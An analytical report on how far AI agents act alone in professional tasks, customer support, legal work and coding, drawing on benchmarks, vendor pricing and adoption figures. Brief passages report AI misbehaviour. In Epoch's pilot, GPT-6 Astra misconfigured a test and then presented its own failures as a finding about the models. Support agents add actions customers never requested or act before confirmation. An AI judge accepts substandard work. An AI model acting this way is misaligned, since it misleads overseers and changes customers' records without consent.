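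Checking the work is a bigger obstacle. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted the same overall share of older models' projects as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it accepted was below standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed, but a client would have had to open the model to notice.

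The index covers many kinds of work, but each project belongs to one field, and a firm that needs only floor plans could use a narrow agent. The scores show that one general model can now do some of the work in many fields, but not whether clients want one supplier for all of it.

### Professional tasks and whole workdays

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers a broad set of professional tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the task is and whom to ask.

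The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a newer alternative to GDPval, in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score on GDPx but is weak at software engineering. A company that wants the best results in every field may therefore still need several general models.

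Epoch AI, a research organization, ran a test closer to a real job, using work its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the models by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

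Epoch could use none of the work without changes, so a score of 65% should not go into the savings formula as a success rate. Work that needs changes saves money only if fixing it takes less time than starting again. Hong and colleagues did remove one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Newer models had not changed the overall result by November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

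Results from simulated workdays are more favorable. On ORGWorld, a benchmark of nine-hour days with changing responsibilities and company rules, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 20%. The leading models can evidently handle a varied day, at least in a simulation limited to the situations its designers anticipated.

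### Does the money come from payroll?

If agents replace labor, companies should eventually pay for them with money they used to spend on wages. Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) reports a survey of 100 senior technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Only 9% funded their AI spending purely by moving money from headcount. Another 20% used only money from software budgets, 21% used only new money, and 46% mixed new money with reallocated funds. Some of that last group may also have used headcount money, so the share that drew on labor budgets is between 9% and just over half. Menlo Ventures' estimate that 55% of AI spending is new money also suggests that payroll isn't the main source so far.

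Technology leaders may miss some of these savings. If a customer service department leaves five jobs unfilled after buying an agent, the technology budget shows only the agent's cost. In the same survey, 18% said their companies were slowing or freezing hiring because of AI, while 32% said AI was helping existing teams without reducing the need for staff. Only 1% expected it primarily to replace human workflows.

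Companies have saved time more clearly than money. In Pan and colleagues' survey of practitioners about deployed agents, 72% gave reducing human task-hours as a reason for building them. Teams they interviewed said that even agents that took minutes were about ten times faster than people. But a company can use the freed hours for more projects, as *The Last Human Gate* points out, and its wage bill then stays the same.

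Battery Ventures found that 53% of the companies saw a clear return on AI somewhere, most often in software development. Only 16% saw a positive return on more than half of their AI projects, and 14% saw no measurable return. Only 6% had a consistent way of measuring returns, so even the positive answers rest partly on impressions. Potts (2026) reported in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also found that AI use at work falls short of the industry's claims.

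Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies directly attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The figure includes only companies that gave this reason in regulatory filings, according to Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The reason is harder to verify than the cuts themselves. A company may cut staff because it expects agents to do their work later, or it may cite AI when the real problem is weak sales.

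Customers may pay thousands of dollars a year for systems that don't replace workers, although Aguirre's account of demand assumes they won't. By the savings formula, an agent that does the eight-hour task described earlier once a month, with a 72% success rate, saves more than $3,500 a year without eliminating anyone's job. A company with enough such tasks could pay a high price for a narrow agent and keep all its employees. Vendors that charge for each resolved support request already sell labor savings one task at a time.

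## How far do customer support agents act alone?

Customer support suits agents that work alone. Requests are short and numerous, company policy usually determines the right answer, and most mistakes are easy to fix. Several vendors also use outcome pricing, charging for each request their agent resolves, so they have had to define what counts as resolved.

### One request from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) tests support agents in a simulated online shop. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has to identify her, find her order and apply the shop's policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't do both. The agent tells her that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Once she chooses the return and confirms it, the agent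 uses a software tool to request the return and a refund to her credit card.

Mei approves this, but no employee does. Her approval protects the shop only against misunderstandings, since she would be unlikely to object if a refund were too large.

The agent's permissions are much narrower than its abilities. It can act only through its 15 tools, 7 of which can change the shop's records. The software blocks some mistakes, such as using a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, but the company relies on the agent to avoid others by following written policy. In a companion test set about an airline, for example, the agent works out how many bags a passenger must pay for, and nothing stops it from entering too low a number.

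A real agent also needs a way to pass a request to a person. Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, does this when a customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, or when the client company's rules require it. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that an employee often gives the final confirmation for subscription changes, billing problems and disputed transactions, after Fin has gathered the facts and taken some of the actions. This resembles a chain in Demirer and colleagues' model, in which a person checks only the end.

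Some companies keep an employee in charge of certain actions. Advisers at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code. They now type a prompt and AI completes the remaining steps, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). For simpler needs, shoppers at the company's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can use its AI tools to track orders and get answers.

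### Paying for results

Intercom charges companies for each employee who uses its support software. Its agent, Fin, could eventually let a company with 1,000 support staff manage with 200. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, points out that under that pricing alone, Intercom would have earned less as its product became more valuable. Intercom kept the charge per employee and added a separate one for each request Fin resolves, according to *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra.

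The main vendors' prices differ mostly in what triggers a charge. The Fin prices below come from Intercom, and the prices for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, come from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*. Sierra, which makes support agents for large businesses, negotiates its rates privately, so its figure is an estimate by Sacra.

| Product | Price | What triggers the charge |
|---|---|---|
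| Fin | $0.99 | A resolved request, or a planned handoff to an employee |
| Fin for sales | $9.99 | A prospect who meets the client's criteria |
| Agentforce, per resolution | $2 | A request the agent fully resolves |
| Agentforce, per conversation | $2 | Any conversation |
| Agentforce, per action | $0.10 | Each action, such as looking up an order |
| Sierra | About $1.50 | A resolved request |

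Decagon, a competitor, also charges per resolution. Sacra estimates that a company spends $10 to $15 when a person handles a request. Suppose the cost is $12 and a company gets 10,000 requests a month. If Fin resolves 77% of them instead of 67%, Intercom earns another $990 a month and the company saves $11,010 after paying that fee. Both gain when Fin resolves more requests without a person, although Intercom loses some of its per-employee fees if the company then needs fewer staff.

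Intercom has much less to gain from making Fin broader. It charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers or actions it takes, so Intercom earns more from a broader Fin only if Fin resolves more of the requests customers bring. Fin would do so if it could issue refunds as well as explain them. A vendor can also earn more by adding a new kind of billable result, as Intercom did with sales.

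In March 2026, Intercom announced that it would also charge when its AI agent, Fin, hands a case to an employee as the client planned. Intercom now earns $0.99 whether Fin finishes a billing dispute alone or prepares it for an employee to confirm, so it has less incentive to remove the employee's check. Pressure to remove it now comes mainly from the client, who still has to pay the employee.

Salesforce introduced per-action pricing in May 2025, arguing that a flat $2 price suits some repeatable jobs but "doesn’t scale for customers who want multiple use cases". An order-status request that takes two actions costs $0.20 under the new pricing. Charging by action makes a broad product easier to sell, but the vendor earns the same for a lookup whether or not a person has to finish the job.

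### What counts as resolved?

Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped", and as assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. When Fin works with another company's support software, 24 hours without a reply from the customer is enough to count as a resolution, according to Fin's pricing page.

A frustrated customer who gives up therefore usually counts as a resolution. However, Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, though this rule wouldn't cover someone who telephones instead or shops elsewhere.

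Intercom sometimes charges a client even though the customer asked for a person. The client can have Fin collect more information before transferring the customer. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved.

The client's support department may not mind if a customer gives up, because that costs it $0.99, while a customer who reaches an employee costs about $12, and any lost sales appear in another department's figures. Vendors have reason to care about their reputations, though, and a client can set stricter rules for handing customers over to employees. But a company that wants to know whether its customers got help should track whether they contact it again by any channel, because the resolution rate doesn't measure this.

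### How many requests do agents resolve?

Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% for its Fin agent in March 2026, up from the 51% it advertised in *Meet Fin 2*. In June it reported more than 2 million resolutions a week across about 12,000 organizations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (2026). Sacra puts the usual resolution rate for current agents at 60% to 80%.

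These figures come from vendors or are estimates by an investment researcher. Intercom's 67% presumably includes assumed resolutions, since Intercom's definition does, but the company doesn't publish their share alongside the rate. The rate also depends on which requests a client sends to Fin. With the same agent, a shop whose customers mostly ask where their parcels are will have a higher rate than a bank.

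Resolution rates don't always rise as companies use agents more. In Salesforce's *The Agentic Enterprise Index*, based on data from its own clients, the share of cases that agents passed to people rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second. Salesforce interprets this as agents getting better at recognizing when a customer needed a person. Clients may also have been giving agents harder requests, or more customers may have been asking for a person.

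The evidence on customer satisfaction is thin. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, reports that AI completes 80% of customer sessions at the Nordic bank Lunar without a person. Of those sessions, 70% get the top rating, which the bank's technology chief says is higher than when people answered everything. The comparison leaves out the 20% of sessions that went to a person, which were probably the hardest. If every customer gave a rating, top-rated AI sessions made up only 56% of the total, so customers overall could be less satisfied than before.

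Salesforce reports that 94% of customers who saw an agent in a chat window used it. This is weak evidence that they liked it, because many may not have seen another quick way to get help. Nearly 60% of consumers who regularly use agents told Salesforce that agents had become more helpful over the past year, but that group excludes people who had given up on agents.

### Klarna's return to human staff

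The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a company replacing support staff with AI and then changing course. In 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). According to Thom, customers were initially as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and resolution time fell from 11 minutes to less than 2.

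In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, according to Fortune (2025). The company began recruiting people again and promised that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept using its AI assistant while it hired people. The new recruits were part of a remote-work pilot that would eventually replace its outsourced agents, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. An analyst at the research firm Forrester said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Klarna seems to have decided that some requests needed better human support, while AI continued to take on more of the others.

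The case also makes early satisfaction scores harder to trust. Either the quality of Klarna's support fell after the first results, or those results did not measure something that its chief executive later thought important.

Other companies have cut fewer jobs. Intercom's leaders said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* that Fin was beginning to affect hiring plans but had generally not led to layoffs, because most support teams had more requests than they could handle.

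### Can an agent get it right every time?

τ-bench, the test with Mei's water bottle, offers a stricter measure than resolution rates. Its authors worked at Sierra, which sells support agents, but anyone can run it. A language model plays the customer. The agent passes if the shop's records end up exactly as they should and its messages contain the required information, such as the two amounts in Mei's case.

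Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Programmers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because automated tests can pick out a working program from several failures. A support customer gets the result of only one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

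pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 out of 8 attempts. Its pass^1 is 75%, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts must include at least two successes.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25% on the shop tasks. If those tasks had all been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks consistently and failed others often. A company can therefore let an agent work alone on the kinds of request it handles consistently and send the rest to people.

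By 2026 the best models routinely passed more than 80% of the original kinds of task, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Sierra therefore added a harder banking test, in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. On average, a task requires information from about 19 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit, and the agent fails if it handles the two requests in the wrong order.

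| Banking test, 2026 | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has since raised the highest score to 51.3% in *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' independent run of the test. If errors were independent and equally likely at each of 9.5 tool calls, this score would mean about 93% success per call, and succeeding on 90% of the tasks would take about 99%.

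GPT-5.2 still failed about 60% of the tasks when Sierra gave it the documents it needed, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. These results fit what Intercom has observed, that companies often want an employee to confirm disputes and billing changes.

Telephone calls are harder still. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* found that voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks on calls with realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't identify the caller, and the rest of the task fails.

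Many models also do too much. Sierra found that they often complete the correct actions and then add one the customer didn't request, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. Grace predicted that buyers would dislike this, and the test counts it as a failure because it changes the bank's records. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without getting permission for a correct action. For example, it could return Mei's bottle before she confirmed.

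The tests have other weaknesses. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so early scores may have been too low. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, still found some impossible tasks and a scoring method that overestimates some models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones. The scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how many of a bank's customers an agent could serve alone.

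### From support into sales

Support agents began as narrow products for short conversations, and vendors are now extending them to more kinds of work over longer periods. In July 2026, Sierra announced Horizon, a platform for agents that pursue a goal over days, weeks or months. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* gives examples such as arranging a loan, closing a sale and getting approval for a medical procedure. In *Sierra Horizon*, Stone (2026) compares the agents to project or account managers.

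These agents also have more autonomy. Sierra says that, unlike agents that follow a rigid procedure, they decide between conversations whom to contact next and what to offer. They have what Sierra calls "full autonomy by default" over how they word messages, though a client can prescribe the wording and require human approval for particular actions. In August, Sierra added a way for customers to make payments and prove their finances during a conversation, which lets an agent do more of a loan application itself.

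The tasks that support agents handle alone have grown less in working time than in calendar time. One healthcare provider is using the platform to schedule appointments with specialists, which can take dozens of texts and calls. If an employee would spend five minutes on each of 40 texts and calls, the job is 3 hours and 20 minutes of work spread over several weeks. That is still far longer than a typical support request, and the agent has to remember what everyone said.

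Outcome pricing helps explain the move into longer tasks. A completed loan is worth much more to a client than an answered question, so a vendor can charge more for it and spend more on computing. Sierra charges Horizon clients for business results and pays for the computing itself. An agent that learns which offers customers accept could also learn to sell them things they later regret, just as a support agent can benefit when an unhappy customer leaves.

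The increase in generality is smaller. Fin now qualifies sales prospects and recommends products, and Intercom wants it to become a "Customer Agent" that handles a company's entire relationship with its customers. Salesforce, which already sells agents for many departments, agreed in June to buy the company, by then renamed Fin, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Selling, answering questions and collecting payments involve the same people and records, so using one agent for all three can avoid handovers. None of this gives a client a reason to want the same agent to review its contracts or write its software.

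Intercom's Fin agent used to write its main answers with general models, most recently Claude Sonnet 4, but Intercom has replaced them with its own support model, Apex 1.0. Franzen reports in *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0* that, by Intercom's own measurements, Apex resolved 73.1% of requests, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lead is small, but Intercom also describes Apex as faster and far cheaper. Vendors with enough support conversations to train on may therefore have less need to buy general models from AI labs, even as their products take on more work.

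On November 17, 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users access to an assistant that shops, arranges bookings and manages returns (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026). Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes it as a personal assistant that people can message on WhatsApp or iMessage. It works for the shopper across many businesses, whereas a support agent works for one company, so its success would be better evidence of demand for broad assistants than another feature in Fin would be. It is too new for anyone to know whether people will use it.

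## How far do legal agents act alone?

Lawyers give agents much longer jobs than customer support departments do. The results are harder to check, and professional rules hold a lawyer responsible for them. The best-known products come from Harvey and Legora, two startups that sell to law firms and corporate legal departments, and from Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel Legal and owns the legal research service Westlaw.

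### From data room to draft report

Before one company buys another, its lawyers carry out due diligence. They read the target's contracts and other records, which the seller puts in an online folder called a data room. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test based on the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent gets a short instruction, like one a partner would send to a junior lawyer. It has to find the change-of-control provisions, which are contract terms that apply when a company gets a new owner. For example, one license in the data room would stop being exclusive after the purchase.

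The data room mixes eight important contracts with other files, such as an annual report, so the agent has to work out what to read. It then compares the clauses, adds up the money at risk and drafts a memo that rates each problem and recommends what to do about it. Some agents also check the draft against the files and revise it before a lawyer reviews it.

Legora describes a larger job, with 100 documents and eight areas of law. Its agent makes a plan and sends sub-agents to work on all eight areas at once. It pauses when it needs a lawyer's judgment, and delivers a draft report about 40 minutes after it starts, with each risk marked red, amber or green.

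| Job | Time for lawyers | Time for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel Legal, 50 test tasks | About 6 hours each | Under 8 minutes each |
| Legora, table matching 82 paragraphs of a claim to the defense | Days | About 30 minutes |
| Legora, due diligence on 100 documents | Up to 3 weeks for a team of three | About 40 minutes |

These are the vendors' own figures, and the last row exaggerates the saving because the three weeks run until the parties sign the contract. In these examples, at most 40 minutes pass between human checks, and less when Legora's agent pauses. A check may come much later if nobody is at work. In Legora's example of a contract that arrives at midnight with the other side's changes, the agent has a reply ready by morning, though it probably spends most of the night idle.

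### Letting the agent choose the steps

These products had less control over their work before 2026. The first CoCounsel Legal relied on preset skills and structured workflows, according to KMWorld's *Thomson Reuters launches the next generation of CoCounsel Legal*. Thomson Reuters rebuilt it on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and released the new version in the United States on August 20, 2026. It makes its own plan from a lawyer's description of the matter.

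Harvey dropped its own legal model after general models beat it on a legal test, according to Sacra's *Workflow Ownership Replaces Model Moat*. It then rebuilt its product around agents that use several models. Customers have set up more than 25,000 custom agents on Harvey, according to an announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean investment fund. That number doesn't show how much the agents do alone, since many could be short routines for a single type of document.

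Parlow and Wilson, in *2026*, explain the change for Legora, arguing that many products sold as "agentic" were fixed sequences of prompts, whereas a true agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used fixed sequences, so letting the agent choose its steps is a real increase in autonomy.

Human approval at the end of a task has changed less. Legora builds review points into every workflow, and Thomson Reuters (2026) promises to keep lawyers "firmly in control of strategy, legal theory, and final decisions".

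### Finding what the agent left out

Some legal mistakes are easy to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A free lookup tool exposes an invented case in seconds, and a citator, a database of how later courts treated each decision, shows whether a real case is still good law. Checking whether the case supports the point requires reading it carefully. A weak argument or a needless concession may be apparent only to a lawyer who knows the client and their case.

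Alexander (2026) argues in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that a real case cited for the wrong point may be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible. CoCounsel now has a tool that checks whether a cited source supports a claim. Such tools make a draft easier to check, but they help much less with finding omissions.

Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to read a set of contracts and write a memo. If an agent does this instead, she needs one hour to check the clauses its memo quotes and another four to read the contracts for clauses it missed. The agent saves her five hours if she does only the first check and one hour if she does both.

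A lawyer cannot check every answer on the largest jobs. CoCounsel can put up to 100 questions to each of 10,000 documents, which makes a million answers. Checking them at one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours, so she has to rely on samples. Suppose the agent marks 9,000 contracts as having no change-of-control clause. If she rereads 300 of them at random and finds no such clause, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain one, which could still mean almost 90 missed clauses. This may be acceptable for routine supply agreements, but she would do better to read all eight of Crestview's important contracts.

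### How accurate are legal agents?

Early AI legal research tools made many mistakes even though they looked up sources before answering. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

By October 2025, AI was doing better than lawyers on short research questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave 200 questions about US law to lawyers, three legal products and ChatGPT. Alexi, one of the vendors, reported that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT and the three legal products scored within four points of one another, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance. At least one major vendor took part but withheld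 its results, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes, so the published scores may make legal AI look better than it is.

Harvey's benchmark, which includes the Crestview task, tests longer work. Its public version has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each task has about 60 criteria on average, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the deal.

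The published scores come from a separate, private set of tasks. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports the May 2026 results. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* report later runs.

| Test | Best agent | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | – | $50.90 |
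| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% | $10.55 |
| Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | $7.33 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet, which alone would have raised scores, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination. Agents have still improved a lot, and computing has become a minor expense. Muse Ember, second in the Vals AI ranking, passed 25% of tasks at 12 cents each.

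If the private tasks also average 60 criteria, Gemini 4 Argon misses about two per task. If those misses were spread at random, it would pass only about 10% of tasks, so they must be concentrated in some tasks. A draft that fails misses about three criteria on average, and the reviewer doesn't know which three. Some misses may be trivial, since the criteria include formatting. The results don't include a pass rate for human lawyers, who might fail many of these tasks too.

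The share of criteria an agent meets can be a poor guide to how much checking its work needs. In the Artificial Analysis run, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, more than Astra for Law, but made 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law.

Evidence on time saved is weaker. In the CoCounsel test of six-hour tasks, experienced lawyers preferred the agent's work to an expert's reference answer nearly 40% of the time. Thomson Reuters ran the test itself, and the eight-minute figure doesn't include a lawyer's review. The independent tests measure accuracy and computing time, but not the time a lawyer needs to make a draft safe to use, which determines most of the saving.

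### Why a lawyer stays responsible

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most US states base their own rules on the association's model. Under the opinion, lawyers remain responsible for work they do with AI, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries by hand on a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

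Courts are stricter about what lawyers file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. Some penalties are now much heavier. Another New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. On November 24, 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Under the liability section's checking rule, the risk of losing a license justifies far more checking than a $5,000 fine does.

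The researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 cases with hallucinated material by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks writes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In effect, many of those lawyers let AI act alone, regardless of what the rules required.

Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI, so it is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. His database also covers only what courts notice, so a clause that an agent missed in a private deal would rarely appear in it.

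Better models make checking less necessary, but they don't remove the limits set by rules on unauthorized practice. US states generally let only licensed lawyers practice law. A vendor can sell drafts to a lawyer, who adopts the work as her own, but the vendor takes a legal risk if its agent advises members of the public on their own cases.

### Small debts in England

England reserves fewer activities for lawyers. Anyone may give legal advice, but conducting a lawsuit for someone else requires authorization. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system writes to the debtor and, if that fails, prepares the court claim.

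The regulator's approval came with safeguards. The client has to approve each step, the system may not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain accountable. One of the founders, a lawyer, planned to check every output at first and only samples later. Under that plan, most documents would eventually go out with only the client's approval, and a client can confirm how much the debtor owes but probably can't tell whether the claim is legally sound.

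Garfield's narrowness makes this reasonable. Many of its cases depend on an invoice and a date, and the size of the debt limits most losses. Human checking would also consume much of what the client recovers. On a £500 debt, one hour of a solicitor's time at £200 would take 40%. Many creditors would give up without the agent, so it can win work that lawyers weren't doing.

### Longer jobs, same final approval

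In legal work, horizon, measured by the length of job that lawyers hand over, has risen faster than autonomy. Vals AI's 2025 test used single research questions, and less than a year later Thomson Reuters was testing CoCounsel on six-hour assignments. During the same period, agents took over planning and the choice of steps, but a lawyer still approves the result. On Feng and colleagues' scale, lawyers have moved from being operators, who do the planning, toward being approvers. Only sampled contract review and services like Garfield come close to making them observers.

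The horizon has risen less when measured by METR's standard of 50% success. No agent passes half of Harvey's tasks when a pass requires meeting every criterion. Lawyers can still use agents for these tasks because a draft with three errors is often a good start, but someone has to find the errors. The agents' unreliability is one reason autonomy hasn't kept up.

### Competition from general assistants

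Most legal professionals already use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry survey that Hicks cites. Anthropic has released 12 plugins for particular areas of law and more than 20 connectors that link Claude to legal software, according to Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI*. OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 set up for legal research, in September 2026. Since November, all ChatGPT Enterprise customers have been able to request access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

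In the Artificial Analysis run, Astra for Law passed 20.8% of tasks and the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15.0%. The difference is about seven of the 120 tasks, so adapting a general model to law seems to help, but not enormously. A model's strength in other work is also a poor guide to its legal performance. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index but passed only 5% of tasks in the Vals AI run. Grupen and colleagues found in May that a different model led in each of three groups of legal fields, which favors a vendor that can switch between models.

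Legal vendors also have material that a general assistant lacks, such as Westlaw's research or a law firm's past contracts. But lawyers can now use Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel from inside Claude, which makes Anthropic a distributor for Thomson Reuters as well as a supplier and competitor. This competition affects the breadth of the products lawyers buy more than their autonomy, because professional rules require lawyers to take the same care with a draft from Claude as with one from Harvey.

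### Who gains from the saved hours?

Many law firms charge by the hour, so saving labor can reduce their income. Suppose a firm charges $500 an hour for a six-hour job. With an agent, the lawyer spends only one hour, on review. Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, so the fee falls from $3,000 to $500. The firm loses $2,500 unless it has other work to fill the five hours saved.

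A firm that charges a fixed $3,000 keeps its fee and can use the five hours for something else. It may have to lower that fee, because under the opinion the same flat fee could become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. A company's own legal department has the clearest reason to buy agents, since it pays its lawyers' salaries and outside firms' bills.

Law firms that bill by the hour still buy agents. Morrison Foerster (2026) gave better client service as a reason for adopting Legora. Clients can also leave for a cheaper firm, and lawyers at a busy firm can spend the time an agent saves on other paid work. Hourly billing therefore probably reduces demand for agents most at firms that are short of work.

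It also gives firms less reason to shorten the review. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) asks when agents' work will be good enough to need only a "quick once-over" from lawyers. If that check took ten minutes, the firm in this example could bill about $83 for a job that used to bring in $3,000.

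## Did autonomy, horizon and generality rise together in coding agents?

Coding is the best place to see in what order autonomy, horizon and generality rose. Programmers adopted AI early and left detailed records of how they use it. They can also find many of an agent's mistakes by running the code, which a lawyer can't do with a contract.

### From one line to a whole project

The dates below are for first public releases, several of which were previews.

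| Date | Product | What it does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | Suggests the next line or function | Accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Writes and explains code in a conversation | Copies the code into the program and tries it |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Edits files throughout a project and runs commands and tests | Sets the task, then approves each action or lets them all run |
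| May 2025 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Works on several tasks in the background, each in its own copy of the project | Reviews the finished changes |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | Does similar work on documents and spreadsheets | Chooses a folder, sets the task and checks the files |

Autonomy, horizon and generality did not rise together. ChatGPT was far more general than Copilot, but the programmer still had to carry out every action. Coding agents were narrower than ChatGPT but had much more autonomy and handled much longer tasks. Generality increased again with Cowork, almost a year after Claude Code.

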